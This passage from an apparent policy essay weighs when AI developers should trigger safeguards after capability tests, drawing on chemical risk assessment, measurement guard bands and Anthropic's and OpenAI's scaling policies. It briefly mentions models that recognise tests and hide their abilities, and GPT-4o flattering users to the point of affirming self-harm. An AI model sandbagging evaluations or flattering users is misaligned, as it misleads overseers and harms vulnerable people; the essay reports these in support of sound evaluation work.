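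But a developer doesn't always need to know the exact bar. If it thinks the bar is between 0.1 and 5 percent, and there is a 30 percent chance that its model has crossed the capability threshold, it should act. If the chance is about 2 percent, which is inside that range, precision matters, and a better estimate of L may be more useful than another round of testing. A developer that refuses to estimate the costs still has to decide when to act, and if it acts at 10 percent but not at 5, it is behaving as if the bar were between them.

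Other industries manage without a single exact bar. Koessler and colleagues describe how UK nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A common framework requires operators to reduce risks between those levels unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics call this standard vague and say it encourages harmful caution. It also requires a risk estimate, which a company may be tempted to understate.

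Letting developers choose the numbers is also a problem because they bear much of C, while other people would suffer most of L. If a developer counted a loss of 100 as only 1, its bar would rise from 1 percent to 100 percent. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set L, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice.

### When other models are available

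Safeguards on one model may prevent little harm if attackers can use another equally capable model. If e is 0.05, the bar in the simple example rises from 1 percent to 20 percent. If the other model is a perfect substitute, e is zero and the safeguards aren't justified at any probability.

Perfect substitutes are rare, because one model is usually ahead for a while and attackers may not know which alternative is good enough. Safeguards on a leading model are therefore likely to be fairly effective at first and become less so as competitors catch up, which supports acting early and reviewing the safeguards later.

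A low e can also be an argument for common rules when several developers face the same decision. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and safeguards on both would prevent 90 percent of the loss. If either company leaves its model open, attackers will use that one. Each company's safeguards would therefore achieve nothing unless the other also acted, so neither acts. If each company's safeguards cost 1 and the loss is 100, a joint rule would be worthwhile above a probability of about 2.2 percent. The rule would have to cover the models attackers would really turn to.

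### The victims of delay

People also die while they wait for useful technology. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes the usual argument, which accepts that delay would postpone medical advances but treats this loss as negligible next to humanity's survival. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts the loss in full. It notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that AI far beyond human ability might prevent many of these deaths. In its simplest model, launching such an AI raises the life expectancy of people now alive from 40 years to 1,400 if it goes well, and kills everyone if it doesn't. In this model, launching is better than never launching as long as the risk of disaster is below about 97 percent.

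That conclusion depends on adding up expected years of life and leaving out future generations. The same calculation would justify killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. When Bostrom allows for safety work that reduces the risk over time, he finds that a delay is often worthwhile, usually one of less than ten years.

Bostrom's point still matters for false alarms, because the harm from delay belongs in C. If a false alarm postponed the end of most deaths by an hour, up to 7,000 more people could die. Righetti's crossing would cause about 3,000 expected deaths in three months. But a false alarm about one model would rarely hold back the whole field, and a filter on weapons questions would hardly slow medical research. Blocking nearly all biology questions, or stopping a developer's internal work, might slow progress. Bostrom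 often favours fast development followed by a short pause before full deployment, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Rules that forbid every option

A developer could avoid estimating costs by adopting a rule against releasing a model until someone has shown it to be safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong rule of this kind gives no guidance, because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A developer that can't show that releasing a model is safe may also be unable to show that withholding it is safe, since defenders might have used the model to fix a serious flaw before attackers found it. Applied consistently, the rule would then forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

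Sunstein thinks such rules seem workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely a disaster is, and ignore the side effects of regulation. All of this could apply to AI. An attack carried out with a model would be in the news for weeks, but a flaw that went unfixed because a filter blocked the model's help would not.

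Comparing expected costs avoids this trap, because one option's expected cost is always no higher than the other's, but it requires probabilities that people may not have. Some philosophers defend precautionary rules that need less information. Boyer-Kassem's *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) rejects the philosopher Martin Peterson's claim that the principle contradicts itself. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* adds that a rule must not also recommend against the precaution it recommends (consistency) and should favour less costly precautions (efficiency).

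Suppose a developer must take precautions whenever it can't rule out that a model would help cause mass deaths. A narrow filter on weapons questions passes the consistency test, because it is hard to see how it could cause mass deaths. A ban on all biology questions might fail, since nobody could rule out that it would delay a vaccine in a pandemic. If both would stop the same attacks, efficiency also favours the narrow filter. These conditions answer Sunstein's objection for some precautions, but they don't settle how likely a crossing has to be to justify acting.

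### Changing each input tenfold

With all the inputs included, the bar for a crossing is

(C + T) / (ehL + T)

where T is the response lost, multiplied by the chance that the later warning is true and by ehL, the loss that a full response would prevent. The table starts from C = 1, L = 1,000, h = 10 percent and e = 50 percent. Each false alarm costs 2 points of response to one later warning, which has a 20 percent chance of being true. The bar is then 2.4 percent. Each row changes one input and leaves the others alone.

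| Input | Starting value | Bar if ten times smaller | Bar if ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguards (C) | 1 | 0.6% | 20% |
| Size of the loss (L) | 1,000 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Chance that a crossing leads to the loss (h) | 10% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Effectiveness of safeguards (e) | 50% | 20% | 1.4% (at the maximum, 100%) |
| Response lost per false alarm | 2 points | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Chance that the later warning is true | 20% | 2.0% | 3.9% (at the maximum, 100%) |

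Changing any one of the first four inputs can raise the bar to about 20 percent, while changing lost trust has a much smaller effect. A developer that estimates a 30 percent chance of a crossing should act in every case in the table. At 5 percent, it should act with the starting values, but five of the twelve changes would reverse that decision.

Some of these inputs are more uncertain than others. A developer can measure most of C from its own accounts, so a tenfold error there would be surprising. Tenfold errors in L and h are plausible, and they can happen together. If both are ten times smaller than the starting values, the safeguards aren't justified even if a crossing is certain. If both are ten times larger, the bar is about 0.4 percent. Effectiveness can also be very low if attackers have good alternatives, which a developer can investigate before release by looking at what other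 available models can already do.

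## Should caution be built into the score or into the decision rule?

If a developer applies safeguards once there is a 2 percent chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold, its caution is in the decision rule, where anyone who reads the rule can see it. A test that gives scores 6 points too high also leads to earlier safeguards. If a missed crossing would be far worse than a false alarm, that error may look harmless or even welcome. Testers might then work only on the errors that make scores too low.

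### The case for leaving upward bias alone

Scores tend to start out too low. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an updated list of research priorities, point out that most evaluations underestimate worst-case risk. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o flattered users to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Some models can also recognise a test and may then hide what they can do. If errors like these lower most scores, adding an upward bias should bring the average closer to the truth.

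Another reason to let a cheap first test err high is that the developer follows up a false alarm with more tests, whereas a dangerous model that is wrongly cleared may not be checked again until after release.

Models also improve quickly. A model that falls a few points short of a threshold today may have a successor that reaches it within months, and good safeguards take months to build. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early precautions can prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence can leave some risks neglected. A score slightly above the model's actual capability lets the developer start building safeguards earlier.

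People pad their estimates in ordinary life too. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix by one member of a committee advising US pollution regulators, gives the example of a traveller going to the airport who doesn't know whether the queue will take no time or 20 minutes. She allows more than the average time, because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early.

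Caution hidden in a score is also hard for a company to remove, because the company can't correct an error it doesn't know about. If the caution were instead a low, openly stated probability threshold for action, a company that wanted to release a model could raise the threshold. This may be the best argument for hiding caution in the score, since it doesn't require anyone to trust the company.

### Known errors and unknown ones

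A developer that knows its test reads 6 points high gains nothing from leaving the error in. With a trigger at 60, the test behaves like an accurate one with a trigger at 54. If the developer wants that margin, it can subtract 6 points from each score and set the trigger at 54.

So the argument has to be about bias of unknown size. Suppose the developer thinks the inflation is about 6 points but could easily be wrong by 4 in either direction. It subtracts 6 and is left with the uncertainty. In the earlier example, where chance alone gave a standard error of 5, the combined error is

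√(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4

Unknown bias makes both kinds of error more likely. For a safe model at 52, it raises the chance of a false crossing from about 5 to about 11 percent. For a dangerous model at 68, it raises the chance of a missed crossing by the same amount.

If nobody suspects any inflation, it does act as a margin, though nobody chose its size. It might still offset under-elicitation, but only by luck, because the two errors have different causes. In this example, leaked questions add 6 points to two models' scores, and weak testing takes 8 points from one and 2 from the other:

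| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True ability | 61 | 57 |
| Lost to under-elicitation | 8 | 2 |
| Gained from leaked questions | 6 | 6 |
| Average score | 59 | 61 |
| Chance of triggering safeguards at 60 | about 42% | about 58% |

Model A's true capability is above the threshold, but its score is 2 points too low. Model B's is below the threshold, but its score is 4 points too high, and the test ranks the two models in the wrong order. Under-elicitation may well be largest for new models that nobody has yet worked out how to use best, where an offset would matter most.

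Accidental score inflation does not depend on how much harm is at stake. Leaked questions may add ten points to scores on an old public programming test and add nothing to scores on a private test of weapons knowledge, even though caution matters far more for the weapons test.

Fast progress is a good reason to prepare safeguards early, but an accurate score is more useful for planning them than an inflated one. Suppose a developer's models gain 4 points every three months, and its latest model has a true score of 52. The developer has about six months before a model reaches the safeguard threshold of 60. If the latest model is wrongly scored at 58, the developer appears to have only six weeks, and it may rush out broad filters that block a lot of harmless work when it had time to build narrow ones.

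### How small margins multiply

Regulators of toxic chemicals had this argument in the 1980s. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser examined how US agencies estimated cancer risks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk by making a cautious assumption at almost every step. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Its estimates for the most exposed person assumed a whole lifetime spent at the most polluted spot, without leaving even for work. When tests on different animals disagreed, it used the results from the most sensitive animals.

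Cautious assumptions may each be defensible, but their effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, their estimate is 32 times too high. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts who tried two values for each of three factors got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. The standard procedure would have used the cautious value for all three factors.

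The same thing happens when assessors think in percentiles. Suppose three independent factors have lognormal distributions (bell curves on a scale where doubling and halving are equal steps) with the same spread, σ. An assessor sets each at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645σ above the middle. The three margins add up in full, but the spread of the product grows only by √3, because high values of one factor often coincide with low values of another. The result lies

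(3 × 1.645σ) / (√3 × σ) ≈ 2.85

standard deviations above the middle, or near the 99.8th percentile. The assessor meant to leave a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the risk and has left about 1 in 450. If each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median, the stacked estimate is 27 times the median risk, while the true 95th percentile is only about 6.7 times.

Caution can accumulate at several points in capability testing. A developer can count refusals as correct answers, keep the best of five runs, report the strongest of several snapshots, and then set the trigger below the level that is actually concerning. There are reasons for each step, but someone who sees only the final decision can't tell how much caution went into it.

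Estimates that are all too high by the same factor stay in the right order, but uneven overstatement can change the order. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B. If assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. An agency that then restricts B and leaves A alone increases the danger, particularly if people switch from B to A.

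Something like this nearly happened with leaded petrol. When the EPA wanted to cut the lead, critics objected that this would add benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate extrapolated from heavily exposed workers to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. The lead estimate counted only effects observed at or near everyday levels, and left out women. Comparing the two figures directly made benzene look worse than it was. The lead rule survived, partly because even the exaggerated benzene risk was small.

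An AI developer can make the same mistake when it divides staff between safeguards for biology and for hacking. If its biology scores are heavily inflated and its hacking scores are not, it may neglect hacking even when hacking is the greater danger. An upward bias meant as caution would then make people less safe.

People also find out when caution is hidden in scores. Nichols and Zeckhauser expect officials who learn that estimates are padded to discount them, and to rely more on what industry can afford or on short-term politics. This weakens the argument that companies can't bargain away an error they don't know about. Once staff suspect that scores run high, each of them can adjust the scores down by their own guess, even when the scores are right.

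### Were the estimates really too cautious?

Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* (1989), thought the critics overstated how cautious risk assessments were. Assessors left out some exposures, such as chemicals that people inhale from hot water while showering, and treated all humans as equally susceptible to cancer. Some of the extra caution made up for these omissions.

He also cited evidence that the cautious methods worked reasonably well. For about two dozen substances with fairly reliable data on both animals and people, one group found that the cautious estimates from animals agreed fairly well with the actual effects in people. Models of how pollution spreads often predicted too little of it. This evidence was limited, but it came from checking the estimates against real outcomes, which is a better test than counting cautious assumptions.

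His mathematical objection was that many uncertain quantities have a long upper tail. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average radon level was about 10 units, but only about one home in five exceeded that. A few very high values raise the average well above the typical case, so a figure that looks exaggerated may be close to the mean. In an example from the National Academies appendix, the median risk is X and the uncertainty is a factor of ten in either direction, which makes the mean 14X, not far below the 90th percentile of 19X. If the cautious value for each factor is no higher than its mean, stacking such values doesn't exaggerate the expected risk.

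That holds at the 95th percentile only when the uncertainty is very large. With lognormal factors, the 95th percentile equals the mean only when each factor is uncertain by a multiple of about 27 in either direction. In the earlier example, where each 95th percentile was three times the median, the stacked estimate is about 14 times the mean. So both sides can be right about different chemicals.

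For AI, the long tail is mostly in the distribution of harm. A test score can't exceed 100, but Righetti's range for deaths after a model crosses a capability threshold is very wide. A developer should therefore use the mean loss, which may be far above the median, in its decision rule. Using the mean lowers the probability of a crossing at which the developer should act, but it doesn't justify inflating the score.

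Finkel's point about omissions applies to AI more directly. As the GPT-4 Turbo example showed, an evaluation can leave out most of what a model can do. A developer that removed every leaked question but left its elicitation weak would deserve his criticism. Developers should work on both errors, since they can't count on one to cancel the other.

The two sides wanted much the same remedy. Nichols and Zeckhauser asked scientists to report a range of estimates with a probability for each. Finkel wanted a full description of the uncertainty, so that officials could choose how cautious to be. Without that description, even experts may not know how cautious a number is. The EPA had lowered its estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of nine. A later analysis found that the agency should perhaps have raised the estimate by half if it wanted a true 95th percentile.

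### Accurate scores and an openly cautious rule

In 1983, a report from the US National Research Council, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, asked agencies to distinguish risk assessment, which estimates how large a danger is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. The report called for a clear line between scientific findings and policy choices, but not for separate organisations. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that this line prevents officials from adjusting an estimate to suit a decision they prefer and scientists from making policy through their choice of assumptions.

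Their own proposal was to base decisions on the expected value. If there is a 90 percent chance that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10 percent chance that it causes ten, the expected number is about two per 100,000. The upper bound is ten, and the most likely value is one. A society that especially dreads cancer can spend more to prevent each case without raising its estimate of how many cases there will be.

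Engineers who check products against a limit build caution into the decision rule, not the measurement. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how. Under the simplest rule, an inspector accepts anything that measures within the limit, but an item measuring exactly at the limit has about a 50 percent chance of actually being outside it. To protect customers, the inspector can move the pass mark inside the limit by a margin called a guard band. A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty (the typical size of the measurement error), which keeps the chance of accepting a faulty item to 2.3 percent or less.

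With a capability threshold of 60 and a standard uncertainty of 5, that band would put the trigger at 50. A safe model at 52 would then trigger safeguards about 66 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if the trigger stayed at 60. The guide explicitly accepts this trade-off, since a guard band reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

OIML assumes that inspectors have first corrected every significant systematic error they recognise. If they haven't, the 2.3 percent figure no longer holds. Suppose weak testing lowers every score by 8 points and nobody corrects for it. A model that scores 50 then has about a 34 percent chance of really being above 60. If leaked questions raise every score by 6 points instead, the safe model at 52 triggers safeguards about 95 percent of the time.

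The guard band should also depend on how low the action probability is and how accurate the test is. If the score is the only evidence about the model, and bias has been corrected, the margins are:

| Action probability | Margin if the standard uncertainty is 5 | Margin if it is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 5% | 8.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 1% | 11.6 points | 5.8 points |

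An accidental inflation of 6 points would be too large in some of these cases and too small in others, and adding questions wouldn't shrink it.

Removing inflation doesn't have to make a developer less cautious. Suppose a model scores 58. The developer reruns the test without leaked questions and subtracts 6 points, then finds that better tools add 3. Its corrected estimate is 55, with a combined uncertainty of 6.4, so the chance that the model is above 60 is about 22 percent. That is well over the action probability of 2.4 percent from the earlier example, so the developer should still apply the safeguards. But it can now see that uncertainty is the main reason, and that a better test might change the decision.

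Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that the full method was a long-range goal. For several steps in cancer research, scientists had no objective way to assign probabilities and would have to ask experts for their opinions. AI developers have much the same problem with under-elicitation, because they can't easily estimate the effect of techniques that nobody has tried.

### Values enter the measurement anyway

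Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate measurement from values so neatly. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

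Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that settling on a probability is itself a judgment that the evidence for that number is good enough.

In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they have results to interpret. In research on dioxin, experts who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Dioxin looks more dangerous if the doubtful slides are counted than if they are left out, so somebody has to decide whether to count them. A grader faces the same choice when a model writes a laboratory protocol that is almost right. Finkel made the related point that "best estimates" also contain a judgment about how bad it is to err on either side.

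These arguments show that no score is completely free of values, but developers can still disclose the choices that matter. A developer might grade doubtful answers both strictly and leniently and report both scores, such as 57 and 62, so that decision-makers can see that their decision depends on the grading. Developers can't do this for every choice, since ten two-way choices would give 1,024 versions of the score, but a few choices probably account for most of the difference.

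Douglas also argued that values may affect how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. A tester worried about a pandemic could therefore grade leniently and say so. Knowingly leaving leaked questions in a test because the higher score leads to safeguards would go beyond that limit.

### When a crossing is too costly to declare

The consequences of a capability finding can also put pressure on the people who make it. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, for advanced weapons or for automating AI research, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and would do the public little good. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure to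 declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

Such pressure can bias the results even if nobody lies. Suppose a developer with an accurate test accepts any score below 60 but repeats the test whenever the score is 60 or higher, and acts only if the second score is also that high. For a dangerous model whose true score is 64, the chance of missing that it has crossed the line rises from about 21 to about 38 percent. To the developer, this would look like careful checking. The developer could avoid the bias by repeating every test that scores within a fixed distance of the line, above or below, and averaging the scores.

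An inflated test makes one-sided checking easier to justify. Staff who have seen several high scores turn out to be wrong have good reason to distrust the next one. They may remove leaks and tighten the grading but put less effort into fixing under-elicitation, because that would raise the scores again. Scores that people allowed to run high for the sake of caution could therefore end up too low.

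The evidence for this is thin. Karnofsky is describing his own company, and the pressure he reports was also part of his case for a policy he helped to write. Anthropic's record is at least consistent with his account. The company put filters and extra security on Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model had crossed a threshold, while it kept finding its models below the thresholds that would have forced a pause. But the models may in fact have been below those thresholds. OpenAI is a counterexample, since it reported that Astra had reached the Critical level even though that finding had heavy consequences.

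Anthropic's new policy reduces the pressure by making the consequences less automatic. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which describe how dangerous its models are, and Karnofsky expects these to be easier to write honestly when a particular conclusion doesn't force a pause. That seems likely, but if a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, no longer requiring one loses some of the benefit of measuring the danger correctly. A better way to relieve the pressure is to remove the consequences that are burdensome and add little safety.

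### Cheap screens and costly confirmation

Upward bias does have a proper place in a first screen, provided that a positive result leads to another test before it leads to expensive safeguards. Take the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and a screen that reads 6 points high. It flags about 99 of the dangerous models and 310 of the safe ones. Suppose a slower test then catches 90 percent of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the safe ones:

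| | Screen alone | Screen and confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 99 | about 89 |
| False alarms | 310 | 31 |
| Missed crossings | 1 | about 11 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 24% | about 74% |

The developer needs to run the slower second test on only 409 models. But requiring confirmation adds ten missed crossings, and if each is more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm, the second test does more harm than good. The calculation also assumes the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same leaked questions, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

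Anthropic made a change of this kind in October 2024. Its first policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep operating on its own. The company concluded that abilities at that level did not require those safeguards, so even a perfectly accurate test could have triggered them unnecessarily. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation.

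Confirmation helps only if it arrives in time. OpenAI got it quickly for Astra, but Karnofsky writes that more than nine months after activating safeguards, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from Opus 4's abilities was high. Developers therefore need a rule for what to do while they wait. If the slow test will take a year, they should probably adopt safeguards that impose little burden before it finishes.

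### Intermediate warning levels

With only one threshold, a developer has to choose between ordinary safeguards and the full set. Intermediate levels let it start with the cheapest measures. Suppose a crossing would cause an expected loss of $5 billion. Narrow filters cost $18 million and prevent half of it, while broad filters cost $113 million and prevent 70 percent. (The costs come from the earlier invented example, and the other figures are invented too.) The narrow filters are worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is above

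18 / (0.5 × 5,000) ≈ 0.7 percent

Moving from narrow to broad filters costs another $95 million and prevents another 20 percent of the loss, so it is worthwhile only above

95 / (0.2 × 5,000) = 9.5 percent

At a 3 percent chance, the developer should use the narrow filters. If the alarm proves false, the developer will have wasted $18 million instead of $113 million. Declaring a lower level is also less painful, which should reduce the pressure to find that no crossing occurred.

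Google's alert thresholds already work somewhat like this. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for the automation of research, each triggering a less demanding version of the full measures. In biology, a developer could tie a warning level to something a trial can measure directly, such as how much sooner novices succeed at growing cells or how often an expert has to correct the model's plan.

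The Active Site trial shows a weakness in this idea. Novices with AI models were usually ahead on the smaller steps, so a warning level based on those steps could have been triggered even though the trial found no gain in the main outcome. That would be acceptable if the level led only to more testing or a narrow filter, but it would be a poor reason to block most biology questions. More levels also mean more thresholds that an inflated score could cross, so a developer still has to correct the bias it knows about.

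### Safeguards with a review date

A review date could stop a false alarm from lasting indefinitely. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and whether the models have crossed the thresholds. This gives the company a regular chance to reconsider an earlier decision to activate safeguards. But it has also promised to maintain or improve its biology safeguards over time, so a finding that a model never needed them would not be enough to remove them.

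Having to explain changes publicly can make safeguards harder to remove. Karnofsky recalls that when staff discussed exemptions or changes to the classifiers, they often pointed out that they would have to explain any change in the next public update. He values this because it discourages changes that increase risk. But it could also discourage staff from removing a filter that does nothing, since leaving it on requires no new explanation. He is "pretty uncertain" whether resisting jailbreaks in these areas was worth all the effort it received.

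In a stronger review, the developer would ask whether it would activate the same safeguards today. It would also have to decide beforehand what happens if the evidence is still unclear. Keeping a narrow filter is a sensible default if it costs little and blocks few harmless requests. A broad block on biology or security work could lapse after six months unless someone makes a new case for it, while narrow filters stay in place.

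No developer discussed here has tried such a rule, and it could be dangerous if a busy company let a useful safeguard expire. An outside reviewer could reduce that risk, but Anthropic guarantees external review only for reports that both cover exceptionally capable models and omit significant information.
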